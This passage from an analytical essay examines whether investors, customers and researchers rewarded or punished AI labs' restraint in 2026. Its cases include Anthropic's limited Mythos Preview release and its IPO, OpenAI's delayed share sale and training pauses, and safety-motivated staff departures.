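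Investors funded leading AI companies regardless of what the companies decided about weapons. OpenAI announced a record funding round of its own the same week it reached its agreement with the Pentagon.

Anthropic weakened its promise to pause building models in the same month that it refused the Pentagon's terms and insisted on limits to how its models could be used. An investor who valued the company more highly in May could have been pleased by either decision or ignored both.

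### The limited release of Mythos Preview

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected organisations, including large technology companies and groups that maintain widely used software, so that they could repair security flaws before attackers had a comparable model. This was restraint because the company gave up sales to everyone else.

Seven weeks later, the funding round valued Anthropic at $965 billion, two and a half times its February valuation. Investors evidently did not regard the limited release as a disaster. But Anthropic's revenue had also grown more than thirteenfold in a year, to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 from $1.2 billion a year earlier, according to AiSeek's digest. A company growing that fast can become more valuable even if it makes several unpopular decisions.

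Withholding the model was also good publicity, because calling a product too dangerous to sell implies that it is remarkably capable. The organisations with access included some of the world's largest buyers of software. Anthropic was also short of computing power that spring and might have struggled to serve such a demanding model to everybody. The limited release therefore cost Anthropic less than holding back a finished product usually would, and investors' calm is weak evidence of how they would react to a more expensive decision.

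A better test would compare organisations that got access with similar ones that asked for it and were refused. If those that Anthropic refused moved their spending to rivals over the following months, customers were punishing its restraint. Only Anthropic has the records to check this.

### OpenAI's decision not to sell shares yet

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, ruled out an IPO in 2026 in an interview that Fortune published on 12 September. Ma (2026) reported in *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* that he called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public and said the company had a lot to do first on safety and alignment. Garfinkle (2026) added in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027* that market conditions were not the reason.

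By delaying its IPO, OpenAI gave up a large source of money that it could have used. Voss reports that the company lost about $38.5 billion in 2025 and expected to use up about $27 billion of cash in 2026. But to go public, it would have had to describe the July break-in and its legal consequences in a prospectus while 15 state attorneys general were asking questions. Berkowitz and Phifer (2026), in *OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*, note that public fear of an AI catastrophe had risen sharply in the days before the interview. Both Altman and Amodei were urging the industry to slow down, according to Huo (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*. In those circumstances, a company could sensibly postpone an offering even if it didn't care about safety.

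Postponing a share sale does not by itself make a model safer. It could help indirectly, because managers of a private company can stop a training run without risking an immediate fall in its share price. When OpenAI paused its most capable training again later in September, it had no public shareholders to reassure. Estrada (2026), in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*, reports Altman's promise not to rush, but Altman made no commitment about what would have to improve first. If OpenAI lists in 2027, outsiders will have no agreed standard for judging whether it waited long enough.

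Anthropic went ahead with its own IPO ten weeks after Altman's interview. Worries about AI safety persisted, and protesters gathered outside its headquarters that day, but it sold a record amount of stock. A frontier lab could therefore still go public that autumn despite safety fears. However, Anthropic's incidents had been less damaging than OpenAI's, so OpenAI might have found it harder.

### When customers would notice a pause

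When a lab stops training its next model, its customers lose nothing at first, because the current model still works. They lose out months later, if a rival releases a better one. Customers' reactions to the pauses of 2026 will therefore show up mainly in 2027, when many other things will have changed.

Voss claims that some business customers lost access to OpenAI's models in the middle of tasks when the company paused its largest training run in August, but names no customer and cites no source. Pausing a training run would also not normally interrupt a service that runs on finished models. If true, the claim would be important evidence, since a buyer cut off without warning has a strong reason to find a second supplier.

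Revenue can show whether customers are leaving, but not why they stay. During the six months when Anthropic's sales grew rapidly, the company dropped a promise to pause, refused the Pentagon, withheld Mythos Preview and froze changes to its training environments for a month. If customers were rewarding its caution, they also overlooked the dropped promise. Most probably they bought its products because the coding tools were good. Sales might have grown even faster if Anthropic had released everything it had.

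About 48% of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft, according to press reports in AiSeek's digest. These companies also invest in Anthropic and compete with it in some products. Cloud platforms usually offer models from several labs, so a business can often switch to a newer model without signing up with a new supplier. This makes a long pause riskier for Anthropic than it would be for a company whose customers could not switch as easily.

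Some buyers may want a careful supplier. A hospital or a bank could lose a great deal if an AI agent misused its systems, and might accept an older model from a lab that monitors its agents well. Such a buyer would need a way to check the lab's safeguards. A contract in which a customer pays more for independently audited safeguards would be much better evidence of this demand than a customer's statement that safety is important.

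### Staff as a market

Labs also compete for a small number of skilled researchers, who can reward or punish restraint by deciding where to work. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had jointly led an OpenAI team on controlling future AI systems, resigned because he thought safety had come second to products, and then joined Anthropic. SignalFire, an investment firm, estimated in 2025 that engineers at OpenAI were eight times as likely to leave for Anthropic as engineers at Anthropic were to leave for OpenAI. This looks like a reward for the more cautious lab, but Anthropic was also growing quickly and its shares were rising in value, so engineers could have moved for the money or for more interesting work.

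Resignations are more convincing when the employee gives something up. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 after losing confidence that it would behave responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said it would not take the shares. Few people care enough to do this, but those who do may have knowledge that a lab would struggle to replace.

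By late 2026 Anthropic was facing similar criticism. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a newly public company losing allies in the safety movement that had helped to create it. Several prominent researchers had broken with the company, some because they thought it was pushing the industry towards self-improving AI. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned over safety, spoke at the protest on the day of the listing.

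Anthropic's remaining reputation for caution did not stop safety-minded people from leaving. Losing them hurts a lab for showing too little restraint, which most investor pressure does not do. But their departures may do less harm than they seem to if the lab can fill the posts with people who are less worried.

A lab that slows down can lose staff too, because many engineers join to build the most capable models. On 30 November Amodei said that Anthropic was moving more than 100 additional people, including several senior leaders, from its model-building teams to safety and security. If many of them leave in 2027 for labs where they can build models again, Anthropic will have lost staff because of its restraint, but if they stay, its caution will have harmed it less than competitors might expect.

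The listing changed the incentives of everyone at Anthropic who owns shares. *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* (Dina, 2026) reported that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day. An employee who has sold some shares can better afford to resign on principle or to argue for a delay. One who still holds most of them can now follow the share price every day, and may become less willing to support a decision that could lower it. On listing day Amodei promised not to let business pressure set the pace of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Reaffirms AI Safety Pledge as Shares Begin Nasdaq Trading* (2026), but that promise has not yet been tested by a delay that made his employees noticeably poorer.
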